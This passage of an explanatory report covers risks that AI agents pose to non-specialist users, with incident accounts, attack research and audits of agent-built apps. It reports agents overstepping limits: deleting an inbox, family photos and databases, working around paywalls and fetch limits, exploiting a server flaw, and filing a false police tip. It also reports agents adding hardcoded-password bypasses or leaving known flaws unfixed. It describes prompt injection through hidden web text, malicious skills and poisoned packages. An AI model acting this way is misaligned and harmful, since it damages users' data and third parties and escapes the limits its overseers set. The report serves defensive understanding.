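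Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue said the agent had lost the original instruction while working in the real inbox. Agent software replaces the record of a long task with a shorter summary, which could explain the loss. A large inbox produces much more text than a small one, so the instruction may never have been at risk during the weeks of successful use with a test inbox.

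*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* takes the case as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The instruction was part of the text the model received, so the model could lose it, give it too little weight or treat it as inapplicable, and the email account would still accept a request to delete. An enforced limit works outside the model. If the agent's connection to the account had been read-only, the agent could still have suggested what to delete, but any attempt to delete a message would have failed.

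The agent's promise that it would not happen again is weak for the same reason. The promise is more text, and it has no effect on later sessions unless the software saves it and supplies it to the model in them.

A typed order to stop has similar limits. It may not reach the model until the current actions have finished, and it works only if the model follows it. Quitting the program is more reliable when the agent runs on the user's own machine. For an agent such as Cowork, which now runs on Anthropic's servers, closing the laptop would protect the files on it but might not stop the agent from working in a connected email account. Before they start, users of these agents need to know where the stop button is and how to disconnect an account from another device.

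Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but few users know as much as Yue about how models fail. Someone who knows less would be at least as likely to believe that an agent would follow a polite, specific instruction.

### Fifteen years of family photographs

In the same month, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise the desktop of his wife's computer. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete what it identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder holding about 15 years of photographs, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

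Davidov posted a screenshot of a message in which Claude admitted the mistake. Its script had run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on a folder that Claude had treated as separate and empty. Claude had interpreted Davidov's request correctly but misjudged what the command would delete. Davidov could have read the permission request carefully and still approved it, since temporary Office files are usually safe to delete and the permission request did not mention photographs.

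The choice of command made the mistake much worse. The script could have used `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders and would have been enough if the folder really had been empty. Because it was not, `rmdir` would have failed and left the photographs in place. A user who cannot read commands has no way to notice that the agent has picked the dangerous one.

Davidov found nothing in the Trash. The photographs were also gone from iCloud, Apple's storage service, which had already synced the deletion. The computer had no backup from Time machine, the Mac's built-in backup program. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored the photographs, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*.

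The evidence for this case is Davidov's account and screenshot, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records it as an allegation. Most reports call him a venture capitalist, but Landymore calls him a developer, so it is unclear whether he can program. His wife, who did not run the agent, had taken the photographs and stood to lose them.

### Business databases

In the best-known early case involving business data, an agent from the app builder Replit deleted a company founder's database in July 2025. The founder, who was vibe coding, publicly blamed Replit. App builders run apps on their own servers, so a backup of the founder's laptop would probably not have included the database. Customers of these services depend on whatever copies the service keeps, or on exports they make themselves.

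Alexey Grigorev, a professional developer, had a similar loss in 2026. He wanted to move a website to Amazon's cloud service and have it share infrastructure with another site. Claude advised against the arrangement, but he went ahead. Claude Code later wiped 2.5 years of records and the snapshots meant for recovering them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. The site said the story had "a happy ending of sorts".

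Grigorev had received a warning and had made snapshots, which is more than many users have. But the warning came before the work started, when the loss was only a possibility, and the agent had access to the snapshots. Tom's Hardware attributed the loss to poor supervision. A user with less technical knowledge would have been less able to supervise the agent and might not have understood the warning.

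### Why a missing backup matters so much

Whether a user can recover files that an agent deletes by mistake often depends on what the user set up beforehand. Programmers commonly keep their work in a version control system, which stores earlier versions of every file, and send copies to another computer, so a mistaken command may take them an afternoon to undo. Family photographs and household accounts are less likely to have that protection, and their owners may believe that cloud storage already provides it.

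Cloud storage that synchronises files protects against a broken laptop, but it also copies deletions, so an agent's mistake reaches every device within minutes. The table shows how much protection each kind of copy would give against a deletion like Davidov's.

| Where the user might look | After an agent deletes a folder with `rm` |
|---|---|
| The Trash | Nothing there, because the command bypasses it |
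| Claude Code's rewind feature | No help, because it does not track changes made by commands |
| A synchronised cloud folder | The deletion spreads to the cloud copy |
| The cloud service's store of deleted files | Recoverable, but only for a limited time (30 days in Davidov's case) |
| A backup on a drive that stays connected | Recoverable, unless the agent can reach the drive and changes it too |
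| A backup the agent cannot reach | Recoverable up to the date of the last backup |

Davidov learned of the loss because Claude reported it. An unreported mistake could go unnoticed until the 30 days have passed. If an agent deletes a rent receipt while clearing duplicates in March, the owner might not look for it until the tax return is due the following January. The receipt would still be in a backup that keeps old versions for a year, but not in one that keeps only the latest copy of the folder.

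KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, recommends instructing the agent never to delete files, only to move them into its own trash folder. This is sensible because it leaves a record of what the agent would have deleted, but the instruction could fail just as Yue's did. The site also suggests a setting that makes the software refuse deletion commands such as `rm`. The software enforces this rule, but a Python program can still delete the same files. KOCPC calls backup the last line of defence.

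Backups can restore files, but many of the things agents do are not changes to files. A backup cannot recall an email, cancel a payment or make exposed information private again. Davidov's advice to keep Cowork away from "anything that is hard to repair" therefore applies to these actions as well as to photographs.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Newer models still take unauthorised steps when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites while the company was testing them or using them internally. These cases show what the models can do under those conditions, but not how often customers encounter such behaviour.

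Anthropic sorted Claude's actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that in one case the flaw was on a university's server, and in another Claude searched a state agency's database without paying the fee.

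Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The same quality makes an agent useful, because a user whose spreadsheet script fails wants the agent to try another way. But the agent has to distinguish an obstacle such as a missing file from one that someone put there on purpose, such as a payment page. In these cases, Claude ignored the difference or failed to recognise it.

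The case that drew the most attention was a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of the killer.

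Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in to websites, open accounts, give out personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so this case fits "persistence" less well than the others, since nothing blocked Claude from submitting the form. Claude did not infer that a false statement to the police belonged on the list of forbidden actions. A non-specialist who writes such a list is likely to leave similar gaps, particularly for websites they have never seen.

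The tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website's records showed it marked as spam and that it never reached investigators. But the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for the delay. If a company that studies its own models took that long to find a false police tip, a user who reads only the agent's final message could easily miss one.

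Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations while it checks its monitoring, and says it is changing its training. Rijo notes that Anthropic's new tools blocked every case in the report, though the company already knew about those cases. Anthropic conducted the investigation itself and was still reviewing transcripts.

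### A comparison of consumer agents

The September 2026 comparison by Olieslagers and colleagues tested personal agents on the kinds of errands people give them. All five researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, the assistant that performed best. They built a simulated world of shops, clinics, landlords and friends, with working websites and inboxes, so mistakes could not affect real people. Another model played the user and answered the agent's questions.

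Some tasks tested whether the agent finished an errand. Others were traps where a careless agent would do something the user had not agreed to, such as emailing someone without approval or repeating a private detail to a group. Each trap had a matching version in which the same action was right, so an agent could not do well by refusing to act. The researchers ran each task three times on each system. Three of the systems were language models with the same tools as Fo and one sentence of instructions.

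| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Correct actions when the user had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% |

The ranking deserves caution because Wajo designed both the assistant and the test, and its developers knew which failures they wanted to prevent. OpenClaw had fewer tools than Fo, which explains part of its low completion rate. The commercial assistants most similar to Fo are missing from the ranking because their makers offer no way to run them on outside tests. The model that simulated the user also made the wrong decision 11% of the time, although the researchers removed the runs in which this changed a grade.

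The comparison between the two versions of Fo is more useful because it depends less on how Wajo treated its competitors. With the guardrails on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unwanted emails, but the guardrail held each message and gave the user a chance to refuse it. This protection, which Yue's agent lacked, meant that fewer of the assistant's mistakes reached anyone.

In trap tasks, the simulated user had to reply to Fo about 0.8 times per run, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 times for the three models with minimal instructions. Because the simulated user read and answered every question, the test cannot show whether a busy person would refuse the bad messages or approve them out of habit. The guardrail for private information also sometimes removed details that the user had asked to share, such as travel dates.

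### How often it happens

Nobody has published a reliable rate of accidental damage for ordinary users. Olieslagers and colleagues say they did not measure how often such violations happen to real people, and a test designed to provoke violations is bound to produce more of them than normal use. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits both the number of incidents and the number of transcripts the company reviewed.

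Measured rates of misbehaviour depend heavily on the method, as two figures for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, show. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own safety document, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of certain coding tests in which the evaluators supplied the opening of its response, compared with 40–48% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The two Mythos Preview figures also count different behaviour, and neither measures how often damage occurred.

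The smaller figure, just under 0.01%, is a rate per completion. An agent that takes 100 actions needs about 100 completions, so it could circumvent a restriction in nearly one such task in 100. Most of these circumventions would probably do no harm, but the monitoring would also have missed some.

An agent has more chances to make small errors in a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that is 95% accurate on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 36%. This illustrative calculation leaves out the agent's ability to notice and correct its own errors. A misnamed file is easy to fix, but a deleted one may be hard to restore.

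Incident reports cannot fill the gap, because they include only cases that someone noticed, made public and blamed on the agent. Yue and Davidov had professional standing, an audience and dramatic stories. A retired teacher who loses a folder of recipes may tell only the family, and someone whose agent deleted one file may never know. Incident databases have the same biases because they draw on the news. The OECD's database entry on Yue's inbox, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), includes an AI-written summary.

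Calculating a rate also requires the number of people or tasks at risk, which these collections do not include. If one in a million of the 35 million weekly users of OpenAI's agents lost something important each week, 35 people would be affected. That would be enough for a steady run of alarming news stories, even though the risk to any one person would be tiny. If the rate were one in a thousand, 35,000 people would be affected, but the news might look much the same because reporters would hear about only a few of them.

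## How can outsiders turn a user's agent against the user?

Outsiders can turn a coding agent against its user through the text the agent reads, the add-ons the user installs and the software packages the agent downloads. Researchers have shown that all three routes can work, and criminals have stolen data through poisoned packages. Nobody has published a reliable rate of such attacks on ordinary users, so most of the evidence shows that they are possible but not how common they are.

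### Why reading, access and sending are dangerous together

A hidden instruction can lead to theft when an agent reads text that an outsider could have written, has access to private data, and can send data out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these makes theft much harder, because the attacker needs a way to give the agent instructions, data to steal, and a way to receive it.

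Suppose a stranger emails the owner of the 140 receipts an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send the owner's tax return to an outside address. The owner saves the invoice with the receipts and asks the agent to make the spreadsheet and email it to the bookkeeper. The agent runs under the owner's account and is connected to the owner's email.

| What the owner changes | Could the tax return leak? | What could the invoice still cause? |
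|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, if the model follows the instruction | Deleted receipts, false figures, emails in the owner's name |
| Leaves out documents from strangers | No, because the agent never reads the instruction | Nothing |
| Gives the agent only a folder of copied receipts | No, because the agent cannot open the tax folder | A leak of the receipts, emails in the owner's name |
| Disconnects email and blocks internet access | No, because the agent has no way to send it | Deleted receipts, false figures |

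The last column matters because theft is only one kind of harm. An agent with no internet access can still delete files if a document it reads contains instructions to do so.

An email connector alone can create all three conditions. The owner could avoid this by having the agent make the spreadsheet with email disconnected, then sending it to the bookkeeper by hand. This would take a minute or two, but it would be much less practical for someone who uses an agent mainly to answer email.

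These limits hold even when the model is fooled, but most proposed defences are not guaranteed to. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement, and that the risks grow with what an agent is authorised to do.

### A web page that led to a leak

In a test reported in October 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI had GitHub Copilot's command-line agent read a single web page containing hidden instructions. The agent was in autopilot mode, in which it works without stopping to ask. The researchers' server received the contents of a file, the kind that holds a project's passwords and keys, 28 seconds after the agent read the page. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, nothing on the screen showed that a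 file had left the computer.

The result depended on the model. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. According to Adversa, users can't see which model is running when Copilot chooses it automatically. Two people could therefore make the same request with the same settings, and only one might lose a file. The 50% rate applies to one attack on one model, so it is not a typical user's risk of theft.

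GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, arguing that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* (三村, 2026) also reports GitHub's decision. GitHub has a point, since the user did ask the agent to read the page and had let it act without approval, but the user did not ask it to send a password file to the page's author. The user also could not have seen the danger by looking at the page first, because the instructions were hidden.

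Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had given a similar answer a year earlier. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft rejected a report about Copilot's chat tool in October 2025 because the behaviour matched the intended design of a setting for trusted folders. GitHub did fix another leak made public that month. Hidden prompts could make the chat tool reveal private code, and GitHub stopped this by turning off images in the chat, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). The fix blocked this way of leaking code, but the tool could still read text from outside sources.

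If a company considers a leak the result of the user's choice rather than a flaw, the user probably can't count on an update to prevent it.

Text aimed at coding agents has also appeared on live websites. On 5 December 2026, the security research team Unit 42 reported 531 web domains serving the same file, which contained instructions for agents to copy a project's entire saved history to an outside server. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* notes that Unit 42 does not know whether any agent obeyed. Nearly all the sites with a recorded address were in two neighbouring blocks of addresses at one hosting company, which suggests but does not prove that a single operator was responsible.

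### Add-ons that change after review

Users can download add-ons, such as plugins and skills, from public marketplaces to give an agent new abilities or instructions. An add-on runs with the agent's access, so a malicious one can do whatever the agent is allowed to do.

Some marketplaces protect users by reviewing one version of a plugin and recording which version they approved. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) did not check that the code they installed was the approved version. Someone who controlled a plugin's source could have replaced it with malicious code, and the agent would still have reported a normal installation. Even a careful user who chose a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted could have ended up running code the marketplace had not approved.

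Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so the swap needed no click from the user. AIR reported the flaw to the companies in June. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Users of Claude Code and Codex are protected only if their version of the agent is recent enough.

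AIR demonstrated the flaw with its own test attacks. Its phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that were exposed, not to actual victims. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected, so it benefits from alarm about other companies' products.

Malicious add-ons can spread widely. AIR says it gained control of more than 26,000 agents by publishing a malicious skill as an experiment. It also reports that 925 skills people were already using were hijacked, which affected 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own counts.

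Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary with the definition. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of the skills examined had at least one critical problem. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 640. Snyk's figure includes skills that exposed passwords, which could be due to carelessness, while the later figure covers only confirmed malice and would miss anything well hidden. Neither figure measures a user's chance of installing a bad skill, because popular skills reach far more people than obscure ones. More than half of the 157 malicious skills came from one group, which imitated well-known brands.

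Once a malicious skill is installed, the model may do little to stop it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes an August study by Yang and colleagues that tested 2,826 hostile skill files. About 96% of the attacks succeeded on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on Qwen Code. The study measured what happens after installation, so it does not show how often people encounter such files. The rates also may not hold for Claude Code or Codex.

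### Compromised software packages

A package is ready-made code that other programs use, such as openpyxl, which the agent installed for the receipts spreadsheet. Programmers have long faced the risk that someone will put malicious code in a package they use. Coding agents extend that risk to people who have never heard of packages.

In an early case involving agents, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools programmers use to build software, in August 2025. The code stole login keys from computers that installed it and tried to use coding agents already on those machines to search for more. Stolen data became publicly visible on GitHub.

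A case from September 2026 did more damage inside a single company. According to Trent's summary of a report by the security firm Mandiant, an attacker took over an employee's active session with a coding assistant. The assistant then recommended a poisoned package, and an employee who trusted its advice would have had little reason to question the suggestion. After the package was installed, the attacker obtained login keys and source code, and malware spread through about 100 of the company's internal projects.

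Uninstalling an infected package may not remove the malware it brought. In October 2026, Unit 42 described malware that had infected more than 400 packages in npm, a public library of code. According to Heaton, it steals keys and can restart when a developer opens a project or begins a session with a coding agent. Trent notes that malware of this type can remain after the user uninstalls the package. A user who asks the agent to "remove whatever you just installed" could then wrongly believe the computer is clean.

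### The Trajectory Labs test

The best comparison of how well agents resist hostile text is a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as a leak of private data or financial fraud. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

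| Agent and setting | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 | 0% |
| Claude models in bypass mode | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automated review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, and two successful attacks are too few to measure how much auto mode adds. The effect of automated review is much clearer for Codex, where it cut successful attacks by about 69%.

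Every agent faced the same attacks, so the test can be used to compare how well they resisted those attacks. It doesn't measure how they would do against someone who studies one agent and keeps changing the attack until it works. The designers had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no tested model faced an attack made specifically for it. A real attacker could also send the same document to thousands of people and would need it to work on only a few of them.

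The number of scenarios also limits what can be concluded from the zero successes, because running the same attack ten times reveals less than running ten different attacks. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with up to about 4% of such attacks working. The 42 successes against Codex with automated review could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

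Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in its article promoting auto mode, so it had an interest in the outcome. That concern is smaller because Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models did not. But the article notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review the week before, which could change the Codex result. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser tools, so the test left out protections built into the companies' browser extensions.

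Other findings show that Claude Code is not immune, despite the zero successes. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports research presented in August in which hostile text led Claude Code to run an attacker's commands in one of Anthropic's own online projects, exposing files and login keys. The attack was on an automated setup rather than a person at a laptop, and Anthropic issued several patches.

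Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode itself by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Auto mode missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because Trajectory Labs' attacks had to fool the agent's model first, whereas Apollo gave auto mode the harmful actions to judge directly. Neither test covered everything an add-on or package could do once installed.

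### What differs for non-specialists

None of these tests measured attacks on non-specialists. How their risk differs from that of specialists has to be inferred from how they work, which suggests more risk in some ways and less in others.

Tutorials are one likely way for attackers to reach users. Someone who wants to give their agent a new ability may follow a video that tells them to download a project, install a skill and let the agent handle the rest. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a harmless-looking project could lead Claude Code to give an outsider control of the computer. An experienced developer might check who published the project or open it on a separate machine, but a newcomer may have no better sign of safety than the video's likes, and popularity seems to be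 a poor guide, judging by AIR's 26,000 agents.

Personal accounts may also hold more for an attacker to take than a programmer's work folder. A freelancer's inbox can contain tax forms, medical letters and messages that reset other passwords. Companies can sometimes restrict what their staff's agents read, but individuals may not have the same tools. For example, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot from using chosen files, and GitHub offers it only to Business and Enterprise customers.

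Many office workers and hobbyists have none of the cloud keys and source code that the npm malware was built to steal. But Trent describes a campaign of malicious skills, also aimed at programmers, that went after passwords saved in browsers and cryptocurrency wallets, which people in any job may have.

A leak is also harder to notice than a deleted folder, because the original file stays where it was. Even organisations with technical staff can miss one. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had exposed images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. No attacker was involved, but the scale suggests that many of the people responsible did not realise the images were public.

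Technical professionals in Li and colleagues' study were no better than other people at spotting a compromised agent. They probably have an advantage afterwards, because they are more likely to know which keys the agent could reach and how to cancel them. The owner of the receipts might change only the email password, without realising that the agent could also read the tax folder and the passwords saved in a document on the desktop.

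## How safe is the software that non-specialists build and publish?

Researchers have found security flaws, often serious ones, in most of the published agent-built apps they have audited. When an agent deletes a folder, the loss usually affects the person who ran it and perhaps their family, but an app on the internet can hold the names, addresses and medical details of people who never chose the agent, cannot change its settings and may not know that a model wrote the code.

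The main studies mostly examined code that a model wrote almost entirely, regardless of who asked for it. They did not look separately at people without software training, so their figures could be too high or too low for that group.

### How a working app can leak its database

Suppose a dog groomer asks an app builder for a booking site. Customers sign in, enter their address and perhaps a door code, and see their upcoming appointments. The groomer tests the site with two accounts, finds that each shows only its own bookings, and publishes it.

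The site has two parts, a page that runs in each visitor's browser and a database on a server. In many apps of this kind, the page contacts the database directly, so it has to contain the database's address and a key that identifies the app. Any visitor can read both with tools built into the browser. This is safe as long as the database checks who is making each request. But the agent may have put the only check in the page, which requests just the signed-in customer's bookings. Someone who bypasses the page can then request everything in the database.

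| Who contacts the database | What they request | If only the page checks | If the database checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer using the page | Their own bookings | Their own bookings | Their own bookings |
| A customer who bypasses the page | All bookings | Every customer's bookings | Their own bookings |
| A stranger who has not signed in | All bookings | Every customer's bookings | Nothing |

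The groomer tested only the first row, where the safe and unsafe versions behave the same way. The missing protection is row-level security, database rules that control which records each user may read or change.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites an official 2025 vulnerability record for sites made with Lovable. The sites' databases had inadequate row-level security, so an attacker could read users' data without signing in. The record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

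Deng and colleagues also found a live, vibe-coded platform for a healthcare provider that exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly check who was allowed to see the data. A second flaw let outsiders run commands on the platform's server and take full control of it. These findings do not establish that anyone stole the records or that a non-programmer built the platform.

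### An audit of 200 live apps

Deng and colleagues found the healthcare platform in a study they first released in June 2026 and later revised. They searched GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, and kept projects in which a model had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This gave them 9,041 apps, 96% of them web apps. The median app had about 8,250 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits. About 11% of the apps were online at a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 web apps at random from that group.

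Two coding agents each audited every app twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits per app produced 11,150 reports in total. Many were duplicates, and the researchers reduced the reports to 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent then checked whether an outsider could exploit each flaw, including by trying a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 1,287 flaws that remained and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

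Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical in severity. The most common type, found in 64% of apps, was a failure to check whether someone had permission to see or change something, as in the groomer's database. Apps with up to 5,000 lines of code still averaged about two flaws each, compared with about 12 in apps with more than 20,000 lines.

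The count is unlikely to be much too high, because two people had to agree on each flaw. It is probably not much too low either, since two outside security researchers reviewed 20 apps without seeing the results and found nothing that the audits had missed. However, Deng and colleagues did not run the same audit on apps written by people, which would also have flaws. All the apps had public code, and people who put their projects on GitHub may know more about software than most users of an app builder.

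### Why the agents wrote insecure code

Two of the researchers read the code, its history and any comments around it to find out how each flaw arose. They traced the flaws to three sources.

| Source | Flaws | Example from the apps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or user did not recognise a security need | 752 (63.4%) | The agent saved backups of user records in the project folder, and the user published them on GitHub |
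| The agent put getting the app to work ahead of security | 274 (23.1%) | To get around a login error, the agent added a second way in with a fixed password written in the code |
| A safeguard or unfinished task got lost as the project grew | 160 (13.5%) | The agent left a note to add password checking later, so anyone who entered a registered email address could log in |

Most flaws in the first group, and more than half of all flaws, broke a security rule that the request had not mentioned. A programmer might know to check permissions on the server without being told, but a pet groomer who asks for a booking site has no reason to request that check and would not notice it was missing when testing the site.

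The researchers blamed only nine flaws on insecure instructions from the user. In one case, the agent was following project instructions to disguise a secret key with a simple letter-shifting code and publish it. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could identify such instructions only when they remained in the project files.

### How much better instructions help

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different request, model or setup would have prevented the flaws. For 70 of them, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models in the test. Each other setup changed one thing from that baseline. None of the requests mentioned the flaw the researchers were looking for.

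| Change from the baseline | How often the flaw returned (210 runs each) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asked for an app "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Installed a skill with security guidance | 11.9% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Used a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

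Asking for an app that is "ready for production" cut the rate by more than half, and anyone can add those words to a request. The security skill worked about as well, but users have to know that such skills exist and choose a trustworthy one. A general request to review the changes had little effect, perhaps because it gave the agent no standard to check against.

Detailed technical instructions made the agent's code much less secure. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed these instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A non-specialist who copies a technical specification from a tutorial could end up with a less secure app than one who describes the same feature in plain words.

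Even the best setup would leave many apps with flaws. For example, if building an app involved six independent chances to make such a mistake, each with an 11% risk, about half of apps would have at least one flaw, compared with about 83% at the baseline rate. The test also covered only the original flaw or a similar one, so it does not show whether the agent introduced different flaws instead.

Luck mattered too. The researchers ran every combination of flaw and setup three times, and in 22% of the combinations the results differed.

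In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but left the insecure code in place, often adding a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing it. Users who never read the code won't see a comment in it, but they can ask for a fix if the agent's final message includes a warning. Deng and colleagues argue that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing the task.

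### Do stronger models write safer code?

An often-cited benchmark from December 2025 tests the security of agent-written code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 186 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. Human programmers had originally built each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed, so the researchers could test both whether the agent's version worked and whether it avoided that flaw.

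The agent that completed the most tasks used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025. It produced a working feature in 57% of tasks, but the feature was also secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working features were insecure. In one case, its password check responded at a different speed depending on whether a username existed. An attacker could use this to work out which usernames were real, but someone trying out the login page would see nothing wrong.

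These rates do not describe the agents people use now, because the newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025. The tasks were also unusually hard. Human programmers had got every one wrong, and the projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, far more than a groomer's booking site would have.

In the more recent GPT-5.6 results from Deng and colleagues' test, the flaw returned much less often with Terra than with the weaker Luna, but the stronger Sol did no better than Terra. This suggests that more capable models do not always write more secure code, although these models all come from one company and later ones could differ.

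Hints helped less in the benchmark than in the later test. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent the exact type of weakness to avoid, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and slightly fewer features worked overall. The benchmark's older model or harder tasks may explain the difference.

### How vibe-coded changes compare with human code

The best source for comparing agent-written code with code that people wrote themselves is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions. It was first released in April 2026, and by September it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The participants were open-source developers who had chosen to record their work with agents, so most were specialists. In 41% of sessions, which *SWE-chat* classes as vibe coding, an agent wrote more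 than 99% of the code the developer kept.

The researchers scanned each project before and after every commit with Semgrep, which searches code for patterns associated with security problems. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate for code people wrote themselves (0.12). The rate for code that people and agents wrote together was 0.15. This low rate suggests that human involvement helps, though developers may also give agents different kinds of work when vibe coding.

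Semgrep can miss serious flaws and flag harmless code. It would probably miss the problem with the groomer's site, because the danger comes from a missing database rule, and there may be no suspicious line for it to match. It can also flag code that builds a file path from a variable, even if no outsider can control that variable.

A third of all the warnings came from a single rule about automation code that projects borrow from other people. Projects often refer to this code by a label, which its owner can later point at different code. This is a real weakness, but it mainly threatens the process of building the software and may not affect visitors to the finished app. If vibe-coded projects use more of this kind of automation, the rule could explain part of the gap. The 3.8 figure is a ratio of warnings, and the ratio for exploitable flaws could be higher or lower.

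Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns. Sessions in the collection averaged about 13 user prompts, so if Claude Code sessions were typical, it asked roughly two questions for every five sessions. Many turns need no question, and most questions probably have nothing to do with security. But an agent could uncover a missing requirement by asking the groomer "Who should be able to see these addresses?", and the groomer would need no technical knowledge to answer.

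### Passwords in a settings file

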